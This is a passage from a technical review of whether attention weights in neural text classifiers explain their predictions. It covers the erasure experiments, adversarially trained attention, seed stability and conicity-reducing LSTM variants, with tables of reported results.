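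Another way to meet the objection is to use weights that the same model produced at a different moment. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on models that receive an image and go through intermediate steps before answering. The experimenters removed the intermediate steps and, when the model answered, kept its total attention on the image constant but distributed it as the model had during those steps. As a control, they used random distributions that were just as concentrated. They concluded that changing only this distribution affects the answers. However, even an idealised distribution recovered only 49% to 60% of the examples that the intermediate steps had helped with, so attention accounted for only part of the benefit. The models and the task differ greatly from BiLSTM text classifiers, but the design avoids weights that the model would never produce, and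 the control separates the effect of where attention goes from the effect of how concentrated it is.

### An explanation or the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other main objection is that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They write that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They also weren't surprised that alternatives exist when a two-class model reduces all of a review's weights to a single number.

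Jain and Wallace had anticipated part of this. They allowed that their search might be finding other good explanations, as when a review contains several passages that are each enough for the prediction. In that case, they would want a map to highlight all of them, though they accepted that others may be content with one. In the talk with Wiegreffe, Jain's side agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, then asked whether we can tell from attention which one the model used.

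Attention weights explain a prediction in a narrow sense, since they record the proportions in which the hidden states entered the embedding. They don't show whether the prediction depended on those proportions, and the search shows that it often depended on them only a little. The weights therefore support the claim that the model used a state, but not necessarily the claim that it made its prediction because it attended there. The second claim implies that different attention would have led to a different prediction, which is false for many texts.

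The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a faithful explanation must be unique, and reject that requirement only where a plausible explanation is enough. They write that if a model can produce several very different sets of attention weights for the same prediction, analysing attention doesn't show how its inputs lead to its outputs. Their remaining objection is that a search through weights detached from the model can't establish which weights the model can produce.

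### Erasing the largest weight

Serrano and Smith used erasure at the attention layer to study the importance of particular hidden states, which neither shuffling nor the search isolates.

Their hierarchical networks followed the design of Yang and colleagues, with attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. In these models they erased only the sentence weights. Their flat networks had a single attention layer over all the words of the text. They built three versions of each kind, one with a two-way recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes only nearby words, and one with no encoder. Across four datasets, this made 24 models, 16 of them with an encoder.

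The simplest test separately erased the largest attention weight in a text and another weight chosen at random, and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's original output and its output after each erasure. Erasing the largest weight nearly always had the greater effect. The exceptions were mostly texts in which the two weights were almost equal and the difference in effect was close to zero. This is the best result for attention in these experiments, since it means that the top of the ranking is not arbitrary.

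The size of the effects is less encouraging. Even when the largest weight exceeded the randomly chosen one by 0.4, erasing the largest often changed the output hardly more than erasing the random one. The table shows how often neither erasure changed the decision of the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders. The IMDB reviews come from a different collection than the one Jain and Wallace used, with ten classes instead of two.

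| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Neither erasure flips the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 89.6% |
| IMDB (ratings) | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 84.2% |
| Amazon (ratings) | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 87.1% |
| Yelp (ratings) | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 87.7% |

In 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, erasing the largest attention weight flipped the decision but erasing a randomly chosen sentence's weight did not. The reverse was rare, occurring in 1.3% of texts on Yahoo Answers, for example, compared with 8.7% for the largest weight. Neither change flipped the decision in most texts, but when only one did, it was usually erasing the largest weight.

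Serrano and Smith found this startling in models that typically choose among ten sentences or fewer. They suggested that repeated evidence is part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, each of which is enough to classify it. The earlier formula for erasure shows the same effect. If every sentence has a readout score of 2, the logit is also 2, and it stays at 2 after a sentence with a weight of 0.6 is erased.

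In this example, the heavily weighted sentence supplies 60% of the logit, so the attention map gets the proportions right. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the map that the prediction would have changed without that sentence. Because of redundancy, the output can stay the same whether the map is accurate or worthless, so erasing a single weight can't show which it is.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

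If a text repeats its evidence, erasing a few attention weights may not change the model's decision, but erasing more eventually will. Serrano and Smith therefore erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped, and recorded the fraction they had erased. They reasoned that a good ranking should put the hidden states that the decision needs at the top, so that erasing a small fraction is enough to flip it.

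The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set that flips the decision. But a text of 16 sentences has 65,536 possible sets of sentences, and for a flat network with hundreds of words the number is astronomical. They instead compared four rankings:

- the attention weights, largest first;
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight;
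- a random order.

With two classes and a linear readout, the gradient ranks positions by how strongly their readout scores favour the predicted class, regardless of their attention weights. The product of the gradient and the attention weight ranks them by their contributions. The following example has a logit of 0.55, so the model predicts the positive class.

| Position | Attention weight | Readout score | Contribution |
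|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.1 | −4 | −0.40 |

If we erase in order of attention weight, we have to erase A, B and then C before the logit turns negative and the decision flips. The gradient and the product both rank C first, and erasing C alone is enough to flip the decision.

In 10 of the 16 trained models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking found the smaller set outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often did slightly better still. The attention ranking usually beat the random order, so the weights carry some information about importance.

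For most models, erasing weights in order of the gradient or the product also flipped the decision after removing less of the original attention than erasing them in order of attention. The difference in total weight was often about 0.25. Serrano and Smith took this as a sign that the rankings differ on the large weights too, not only on the order of the many small ones.

The test favours the gradient ranking because a gradient with respect to the attention weights estimates what happens when those weights change, which is also what the test measures. Ju and colleagues warn about this kind of bias, where a test favours the method most like it. But if a smaller set of weights flips the model's decision, that remains true whichever ranking found the set. Serrano and Smith did not treat the gradient as the correct ranking, and used it only to show that a smaller set existed than the one found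 by ranking on attention.

In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the hidden state ranked first by gradient flipped fewer decisions than erasing the one with the most attention. A hidden state can have a very high readout score but an attention weight of almost zero, so erasing it has almost no effect. In all 24 models, erasing the hidden state ranked first by the product of gradient and attention weight flipped more decisions than erasing the one with the most attention. For identifying a single important hidden state, the attention weight is thus often a better guide than the gradient, and their product is better than either.

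The test also puts attention at a disadvantage when a hidden state counts against the predicted class, like D in the example. Such a state may well deserve a large weight because it affects the model's output, but erasing it makes the decision firmer and so wastes a step. The gradient and the product have signs, so they rank such states last. Serrano and Smith acknowledged that attention might do better if importance included influence towards any class. That definition would still not justify reading an attention map as the reasons for the predicted class.

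### How late the decisions flip

In the flat networks with recurrent encoders, the decision often stayed the same until very few words were left. In several of the plots, the median fraction of words erased before the decision changed was at or near 1. These texts have up to hundreds of words, and a softmax typically gives a few of them large weights and the rest very small ones. All the words that look dark on the attention map can therefore be erased without changing the decision. Serrano and Smith concluded that, in many cases, the heavily weighted states were not the real reason for the decision. They added that if a decision depends on hundreds of words together, even a correct list of them would be too long to serve as an explanation.

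The conclusion about reasons is slightly too strong. If two hundred hidden states all favour the same class, erasing the hundred with the highest weights leaves the decision intact, even though those hundred supplied most of the logit. Late flips show that the heavily weighted states were not necessary, but the model may still have used them. Decisions flipped much sooner in models with a convolutional encoder or no encoder, so some of the redundancy probably comes from the recurrent encoder rather than the text.

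Late flips also raise a doubt about the method, because the altered weights may produce embeddings unlike any the readout was trained on. Once 95% of the attention is erased, rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 20. The decision then depends on hidden states that had almost no influence during normal use, and training put little pressure on the readout to handle them well. When erasing weights never changed the decision, Serrano and Smith replaced the embedding with a vector of zeros, and they excluded texts whose decision still did not change.

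A linear readout reduces the problem somewhat because it responds to each hidden state in the same way regardless of the others. Changing the attention weights therefore can't make it operate differently, as it could with the large nonlinear readout used by Lin and colleagues.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured how unusual such interventions are for a language model. The study took two versions of Gemma-2b, a small transformer, and set the attention on apparently important words in film-review sentences to zero. It counted an altered example as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. In the version trained further on the task, at most 0.1% of the altered examples were abnormal, compared with 63% to 81% in a general-purpose version that follows instructions, depending on the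 method used to pick the words. The classifiers in the erasure experiments resemble the version trained for one task, which is mildly reassuring. But their architecture is different, and an intervention that is harmless in one model may not be harmless in another.

### Can anyone change attention alone?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, rejected both sets of experiments on philosophical grounds. They relied on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which one thing explains another if changing the first would change the second. Showing this requires a surgical intervention, which changes the supposed cause while holding the other relevant factors constant. They argued that attention in a deep network does not permit such an intervention, because the weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute. They concluded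 that attention can't provide causal explanations, and recommended that researchers look for other kinds, such as mathematical ones.

They also noted that an alternative set of weights might reflect a real causal relationship that people find unintuitive. An attention map is therefore not wrong just because it looks strange, though Jain and Wallace's comparison of "waste" and "was" tends to obscure this.

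The impossibility claim is harder to accept. Both experiments held the hidden states and the readout constant, and the weights can affect the output only through the weighted sum. Grimsley and colleagues seem to require that the intermediate steps stay constant too, but causal explanations normally allow the steps between cause and effect to change. In their example, D affects H only through other factors in a network of causes, and they say that no surgical intervention can explain the relationship. By that standard, a light switch could not explain why a lamp went on, because it works through the wiring.

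Their criticism does apply to a single weight. Erasing one weight raises others, and some of the effect may come from those others, as in the earlier example, where erasing a position with a readout score of zero raised the logit. The criticism applies even more to words, since changing a word changes both the hidden states and the weights. Bastings and Filippova cite the argument when they ask whether critics of attention have assumed a causal definition of explanation. Jain and Wallace did assume one, at least implicitly. They asked whether the prediction would have been different if the model had attended to something else, and fixing the hidden states while changing all the weights at once is a suitable intervention for that question.

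## What happens when models are retrained with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no model had produced Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. In their own experiments, they trained each model with the weights in question from the start. They reasoned that if attention is a faithful explanation, it should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful outside the model that learned it. They tested these conditions in four ways, using the BiLSTM with additive attention and six of the single-text datasets from Jain and Wallace's study.

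### Equal weights from the start

In the simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a BiLSTM whose attention weights were always equal, so that it averaged the hidden states. If this model predicts as well as one with learned weights, the task doesn't require attention. It is then unsurprising that very different weights don't change the predictions, and we can't use that dataset to determine whether attention explains them.

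The table gives their F1 scores. The last column comes from *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), in which Tutek and Šnajder trained similar BiLSTMs normally and made the attention weights equal only after training.

| Dataset | F1, learned weights | F1, retrained with equal weights | Loss from retraining | Loss from swapping after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
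| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.098 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from the remaining tests, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. The smaller losses are within the ordinary variation between training runs. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained a similar BiLSTM ten times, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on SST, 1.3 on IMDB and 0.3 on AG News. Only the two clinical datasets clearly require attention by this test.

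However, a model can come to depend on its attention weights even if it could have learned the task without them. On 20 Newsgroups, retraining with equal weights lowers the score by less than one point, but swapping them into a trained model lowers it by almost ten. The difference is greatest for diabetes. A discharge summary has about 1,858 tokens, so if five of them indicate diabetes, equal weights give those five a combined weight of 0.003. A readout trained with most of the weight on such tokens then misses nearly every case. During retraining, the encoder can spread the evidence over more positions, or the readout can respond more strongly to it.

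Some of the loss from swapping in uniform weights may occur because the readout wasn't trained on averaged hidden states. Even so, the uniform baseline is better evidence about datasets than about models. It identifies tasks that some model can perform without attention, but it can't establish that a particular trained model doesn't use its attention weights.

### Eight random seeds

Training starts from random parameters and processes the texts in random order, so two runs of the same program give different models. Jain and Wallace had not measured how much the attention weights differ between such runs. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether a JSD of 0.5 between a model's weights and an alternative set is unusual.

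Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little from seed to seed. On the diabetes task, they varied widely for patients without the disease, the same group for whom Jain and Wallace's search had found very different alternative weights. That search result is therefore less impressive, because ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot on these texts.

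Madhyastha and Jain found more variation in a larger experiment. They trained BiLSTMs and convolutional models with ten seeds on Jain and Wallace's datasets, and repeated some comparisons with a hundred. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important positions differed between seeds. They mostly compared the top 20% of positions, and two unrelated selections of that size would differ in about 80%, so the maps from different seeds overlap more than chance would predict but still differ substantially. Diabetes was again the least stable dataset. In one example, two sentiment classifiers were both correct and confident about a text but attended to completely different words.

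They argued that the factors behind a decision should be about the same whatever the random seed. This seems too strict, because two models can reach the same label in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. Comparing attention maps doesn't show whether the models work differently or the maps are arbitrary. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about importance scores in general. When two models agree on a label, different scores are not conclusive evidence that the models work differently.

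Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in gradient scores and LIME explanations, so anyone who rejects attention maps because they change with the seed would have to reject these too. The variation also depends on how the model is trained. Averaging the model's parameters over training made all three kinds of explanation more consistent, usually with little effect on accuracy. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that weight decay, a common training setting that keeps parameters small, makes attention heads in transformers considerably more stable across seeds. A more stable map is not necessarily more faithful, though, since a method that always shaded the first word would be perfectly stable however the model made its predictions.

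### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

For their third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights from the BiLSTM in a model that processes each word separately. This model is built like Jain and Wallace's models with an averaging encoder, except that its attention weights for each text come from outside the model and stay fixed during training and testing. Because it can't combine "not" with "good", it relies on those weights to emphasise the right words.

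Suppose the model has learned a readout score of −2 for "not", 2 for "good" and 0 for the other words in "not a good film". With weights of 0.6 on "not" and 0.25 on "good", the logit is −0.7 and the model correctly labels the phrase negative. If the two weights are swapped, the logit is 0.7 and the label is wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter compared equal weights, weights that the word-level model learned, and weights from the trained BiLSTM. The table gives F1 scores.

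| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The order is the same on all four datasets. The differences on SST are small enough to be chance, but on diabetes the BiLSTM's weights nearly double the score. With these weights, the word-level model does better than a full BiLSTM with equal weights (for example, 0.905 against 0.879 on IMDB) and matches the BiLSTM that supplied the weights (0.902). Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights are not arbitrary and encode a measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

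This is good evidence that the weights contain information about the task, but much weaker evidence that they are faithful to the BiLSTM. If a person who had never seen the BiLSTM marked the opinion words in each review, those marks would probably guide the word-level model well too, even though they would contain no information about how the BiLSTM reached its predictions.

Jain, Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, who came from both sides of the dispute, later relied on this distinction in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They scored the words of a text with one classifier, kept only the highest-scoring words, and trained a second classifier on those words. When they used attention to score the words and kept 30% of each film review, the second classifier had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier that read the full reviews. They stress that the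 scores need not be faithful to the first classifier. The selected words faithfully explain only the second classifier's predictions, because it saw no other words, and they don't explain how it used them.

The scoring of the guide test is another problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how often the guided model gave the correct label, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve correct labels, since an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. If a BiLSTM misclassifies a review because it relied on a misleading phrase, faithful weights will emphasise that phrase and push the guided model towards the same mistake, which lowers the weights' score. Scoring the guided model on how often it agrees with the BiLSTM would avoid this problem. High agreement wouldn't prove faithfulness, though, because the BiLSTM processes the whole text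 before it sets the weights, so the weights may encode part of its prediction.

Faithful weights can also fail the test. A BiLSTM that reads "not a good film" with a weight of 0.6 on "good" and 0.25 on "not" can still classify it correctly if the hidden state at "good" encodes the negation. The word-level model gets it wrong with the same weights. Weights therefore do well on the test only if they emphasise words that are informative by themselves, and a BiLSTM can predict correctly without such weights.

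### A model trained to attend elsewhere

The fourth test meets the objection to Jain and Wallace's search directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, which they called an adversary, to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different positions. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

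Here $\hat y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ are the adversary's output and attention weights, and $\hat y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are those of the original model. The loss does not use the correct labels. Its first term penalises any difference in output between the two models, and its second rewards a difference in attention, measured by the KL divergence and scaled by $\lambda$.

Suppose the adversary puts nearly all its weight on a word to which the original gave 0.0001. The KL divergence is then about 9.2. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, the KL term lowers the loss by about 0.009, so the change reduces the total loss if it moves the output by a TVD of less than 0.009. Unlike the per-text search, training can't choose the weights for each text separately, because a single set of parameters produces the weights for every text, including test texts not used in training.

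Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with many values of $\lambda$ and plotted the average TVD between each adversary's predictions and the original model's against the average JSD between their attention weights. If the TVD rises as soon as the weights start to change, attention is hard to manipulate. If the TVD stays nearly flat until the JSD is large, the weights can change a lot with little effect on the predictions.

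Most of the curves were flat. On IMDB, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.001 increased the average JSD from 0.04 to 0.62, while the TVD rose only from 0.011 to 0.022 and the F1 score stayed at about 0.905. Raising the JSD to its maximum of about 0.69 increased the TVD to 0.038 and lowered the F1 score to 0.888. On SST, the weights could change almost arbitrarily without any extra change in the output. The clearest exception was the group of patients with diabetes, where the TVD rose early, which fits the earlier finding that a few words nearly determine the diagnosis.

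The table shows the adversary with the highest F1 score among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The last column gives the TVD for an adversary trained only to copy the predictions, with no reward for attending elsewhere.

| Dataset | Original F1 | Adversary F1 | JSD | TVD | TVD with $\lambda$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
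| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

These adversaries are about as accurate as the original models, and most of the difference in their outputs would be there even without the reward. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose them by their scores on the test texts, which slightly inflates those scores, but the other adversaries with similar JSDs did almost as well.

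Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the experiment on seven datasets. The most extreme result was on AG News, where the adversary's attention weights had an average JSD of 0.664 from the original weights, but its predictions had a TVD of only 0.009 from the original predictions and its accuracy was the same, at 96%. Wiegreffe and Pinter had excluded AG News because a model does just as well on it without attention. On question answering and sentence-pair tasks, the method did not produce clearly different weights. Attention may be harder to change in these tasks, or this way of training may just not have found the alternatives.

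The results support part of each side's case. Jain and Wallace had suspected that a model could attend to different words and still make the same predictions, and the retrained models did so. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted this and wrote that it should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction. But they also found that the per-text search had considerably exaggerated how freely attention can change, since it reached larger differences in attention with smaller changes in output than any trained adversary. For one review containing the words "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. In a later summary, Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against a one-size-fits-all stance on attention and encouraged researchers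 to run the tests on their own tasks.

An adversary might not prove the original weights unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the experiment as an example of disproof by counterexample, in which an explanation method is judged unfaithful because it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. They point out that this argument assumes models with the same predictions also reason the same way. That assumption is doubtful here, because the adversary has its own encoder and readout as well as its own attention layer. It may depend on different hidden states, in which case each set of weights could be faithful to its own model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that many different networks perform a task equally well, and that even a perfectly faithful explanation covers only one of them.

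Jain and Wallace's search avoids this weakness by keeping the original encoder and readout, but it uses weights that the model never computes, whereas the adversary is a different model that computes its own. The adversary does show that good predictions don't determine where a model attends. Someone who has only the predictions and a sensible-looking attention map therefore can't infer that the model needed to attend where the map shows.

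Tutek and Šnajder also questioned the method because an adversary that copies the original model's outputs has to copy its mistakes too, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the text and so towards similar attention. If they are right, the attention of models trained on the correct labels could differ even more. They also noted that a high JSD doesn't show whether the adversary attends to a legitimate alternative, such as a second enthusiastic sentence in the same review, or to words unrelated to the label.

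### Why the adversary's weights make poor guides

Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to make that distinction with the word-level model. They argued that if the adversary's weights are as good an explanation as the original weights, both sets should be equally useful as guides. They used adversaries trained with $\lambda$ = 0.001. The last row of the table gives the F1 score of a program that labels every text positive.

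| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD between adversary and original weights | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| F1 of the adversary itself | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| F1 of the word-level model guided by the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| F1 of always answering "positive" | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On SST and IMDB, the adversary's weights are much worse guides than equal weights, which scored 0.812 and 0.863. The model guided by the adversary's weights does either slightly better or worse than a program that ignores the text. On diabetes, the adversary's weights are better guides than equal weights but much worse than the original model's, which scored 0.753. The adversary was also less accurate than the original model on diabetes, which may partly explain why its weights are poor guides there.

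Wiegreffe and Pinter took the failures as evidence that the original weights capture something about the relationship between words and labels that is hard to replace. The IMDB scores suggest a more specific explanation, that the adversary attends to uninformative words whose hidden states have picked up the sentiment of the review. The adversary has an F1 score of 0.905 with its weights, while the word-level model scores 0.700 with the same weights on the same texts. The word-level model is complex enough for the task, since it scored 0.905 with the original weights. The hidden states that the adversary relies on must therefore contain evidence from other words, which the word vectors at those positions lack.

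If so, the adversary's weights could be an accurate guide to its own hidden states and still be useless to a model that receives only words. Wen and colleagues found evidence for this. They ranked the hidden states of each text by attention weight and estimated, for each rank, the mutual information between the hidden states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They then compared attention with mutual information, using a version of the Kendall correlation that gives more importance to the top ranks. For ordinary BiLSTMs with additive attention, the correlation averaged 0.92. For the adversaries, it was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower than for the corresponding ordinary models. An adversary's attention weights therefore indicate which hidden states are informative about its own output almost as reliably as an ordinary model's do.

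Wen and colleagues also froze the hidden states of a trained BiLSTM and trained a new attention layer on them. The new weights correlated with how informative the states were at least as well as the original weights had. When they instead fixed the attention weights and trained the encoder and readout, the correlation fell on all eleven datasets, so it seems to come from training the attention layer. However, their measure is an average over many texts, and it reflects how much information a hidden state contains, not whether the readout uses that information for a particular prediction. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't connect the output to the input words.

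Anaemia is the only dataset where the adversary's weights guided the word-level model as well as the original weights did, with F1 scores of 0.932 and 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that most of the summaries are positive, and that positive summaries tend to contain a few words that strongly indicate the label, which an adversary can't easily do without. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets.

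This may be part of the answer, but the difference is small. On IMDB, the weights are nearly useless at a JSD of 0.615, and a reduction of 0.04 seems unlikely to make them perfect. Guides also matter less on anaemia, because equal weights already give 0.873. A summary of some 2,000 tokens may also mention the relevant facts in several places, so the adversary's attention could shift from one set of informative words to another, which would be a real second explanation.

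The failures on SST and IMDB also make the original weights' success as guides more meaningful. A BiLSTM can predict well while attending to words that are uninformative by themselves, but on these datasets the ordinarily trained ones tended to give heavy weight to words that a model without context could use. The training objective doesn't guarantee this. Models can also be trained to give little attention to words that they still use, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note in their survey *Is Attention Explanation? An Introduction to the Debate*.

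## How the encoder weakens the link, and attempts to restore it

The success of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models suggests that the encoder carries evidence from one position to another. Several groups have tested this by changing the encoder. Others have tried to train models in which a heavily weighted position again represents the word that appears there.

### Less context, earlier flips

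When Serrano and Smith erased attention weights in flat networks with a recurrent encoder, many decisions stayed the same even after nearly all the weights were gone. Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, whose hidden states draw on at most two words to either side, and sooner still with no encoder. On Amazon reviews with no encoder, only 12.4% of texts required erasing more than half of the weights to change the decision, even with the least efficient of the four erasure orders.

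Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. If "terrible" leaves a trace at two hundred positions, erasing the attention weight at the word's own position leaves the other traces in place. They point to a similar effect in machine translation, where recurrent encoders can shift a word's signal to a neighbouring position, which puts alignments off by one.

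However, models without an encoder also tended to flip their decisions sooner when weights were erased in random order. This suggests that they are more fragile in general, so the early flips cannot all be attributed to the attention ranking. The comparison between rankings is better evidence. Without an encoder, ranking by attention weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better, whereas with an encoder it often did much worse. Narrower context also reduced accuracy. On Yelp, the flat networks scored 62.3% with the recurrent encoder, 60.7% with the convolutional one and 58.2% with none.

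Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, found the same pattern when they tested words rather than hidden states, by deleting words from the input and rerunning the whole model. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete before the model's decision changed, across five datasets and two kinds of attention. The GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and BERT is a large pretrained transformer.

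| Encoder | Words ranked by attention weight | Words ranked by weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59% | 52% |
| GRU | 57% | 43% |
| LSTM | 56% | 44% |
| Convolutional | 45% | 27% |
| Each word separately | 41% | 17% |

An experiment by Meister and colleagues suggests that where the encoder puts the evidence depends on training. They reused the parameters of a trained BiLSTM and pushed its attention away from the original weights, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 90% to 76%. When they instead trained a whole new model to attend elsewhere, its weights differed from the originals by just as much (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.67), but accuracy stayed at 90%. The new encoder had probably learned to put the evidence at the positions that the new attention weighted heavily.

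### Hidden states in a narrow cone

If the encoder puts much the same information at every position, the hidden states should resemble one another. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state in a text and the mean of them all:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\left(h_t, \bar h\right), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} h_s$$

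A value of 1 means that all the hidden states point in the same direction. Attention weights are never negative, so the weighted sum always lies inside the cone that the hidden states span. In a narrow cone, even very different weights give sums that point in nearly the same direction. We can see why by writing each hidden state as the mean plus a deviation, $h_t = \bar h + d_t$. For two sets of weights $a$ and $b$ that each sum to 1, the mean cancels:

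$$\sum_t a_t h_t - \sum_t b_t h_t = \sum_t (a_t - b_t)\, d_t$$

The choice of weights can change the vector that the readout receives only through the deviations. If the deviations are small, that vector is almost the same whichever words the attention map weights most heavily.

Across twelve datasets, counting the three bAbI tasks as one, Mohankumar and colleagues found conicities of 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs. A set of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length has a conicity of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.23 for a sentence of 19 words and 0.02 for a discharge summary of 1,858. Randomly directed vectors have about the same conicity. The LSTM's conicity was 0.68 on SST and 0.61 on the diabetes summaries, so its hidden states are far more alike than unrelated vectors.

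Conicity is an imperfect measure of how much the weights matter, though, because it depends only on angles. The three hidden states used earlier, (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4), have a conicity of 0.88. Adding (10, 10) to each raises the conicity above 0.99, but the difference between any two weighted sums stays the same, and a linear readout can cancel the addition with a constant.

Tutek and Šnajder measured this more directly by passing each hidden state through the readout by itself and recording the probability it gave to the predicted class, for texts the model had classified correctly. In their BiLSTMs with additive attention, the average over positions was 0.89 on AG News and 0.71 on SST, where 0.5 would be neutral, so a typical single position in a news item was enough for a confident prediction. The average was only 0.57 on the anaemia summaries, where changing the weights also does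 more damage.

### Making the hidden states differ

Mohankumar and colleagues built two models with lower conicity. Their orthogonal LSTM changes the encoder itself. At each position it computes an ordinary LSTM output $\hat h_t$, then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum $s_t$ of all earlier hidden states:

$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t \cdot s_t}{s_t \cdot s_t}\, s_t$$

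For example, if the hidden state at the first word is (1, 0) and the LSTM computes (3, 2) at the second, the subtraction removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 2).

The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary encoder and adds conicity to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient (0.5 for single-text classification). The hidden states can therefore stay somewhat similar where prediction requires it. The table compares both models with the ordinary LSTM and with a model that processes each word separately before attention.

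| Dataset | Conicity: ordinary | Conicity: diversity | Conicity: orthogonal | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: diversity | Accuracy: orthogonal | Accuracy: separate words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 81.79% | 79.95% | 80.05% | 80.05% |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 89.49% | 88.54% | 88.71% | 88.29% |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 92.31% | 91.99% | 87.05% | 85.39% |
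| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 93.55% | 91.03% | 92.15% | 87.68% |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 78.23% | 76.96% | 76.46% | 75.35% |
| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 63.07% | 58.19% | 54.30% | 37.40% |

Mohankumar and colleagues describe the new models as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary LSTM and much more accurate than the model without context. This is fair for the diversity LSTM on the diabetes summaries, but not for the sentiment datasets in the table. Lowering the conicity removed all of the LSTM's advantage over the model without context on SST, and most of it on IMDB.

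The attention weights did better on the usual tests in both new models. Erasing the weights from largest to smallest flipped decisions much sooner than in the ordinary LSTM, except in paraphrase detection, which requires comparing whole sentences. Shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, whereas on several datasets it had barely affected the ordinary LSTM. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the design, since lowering the conicity makes the weighted sums differ more when the weights change.

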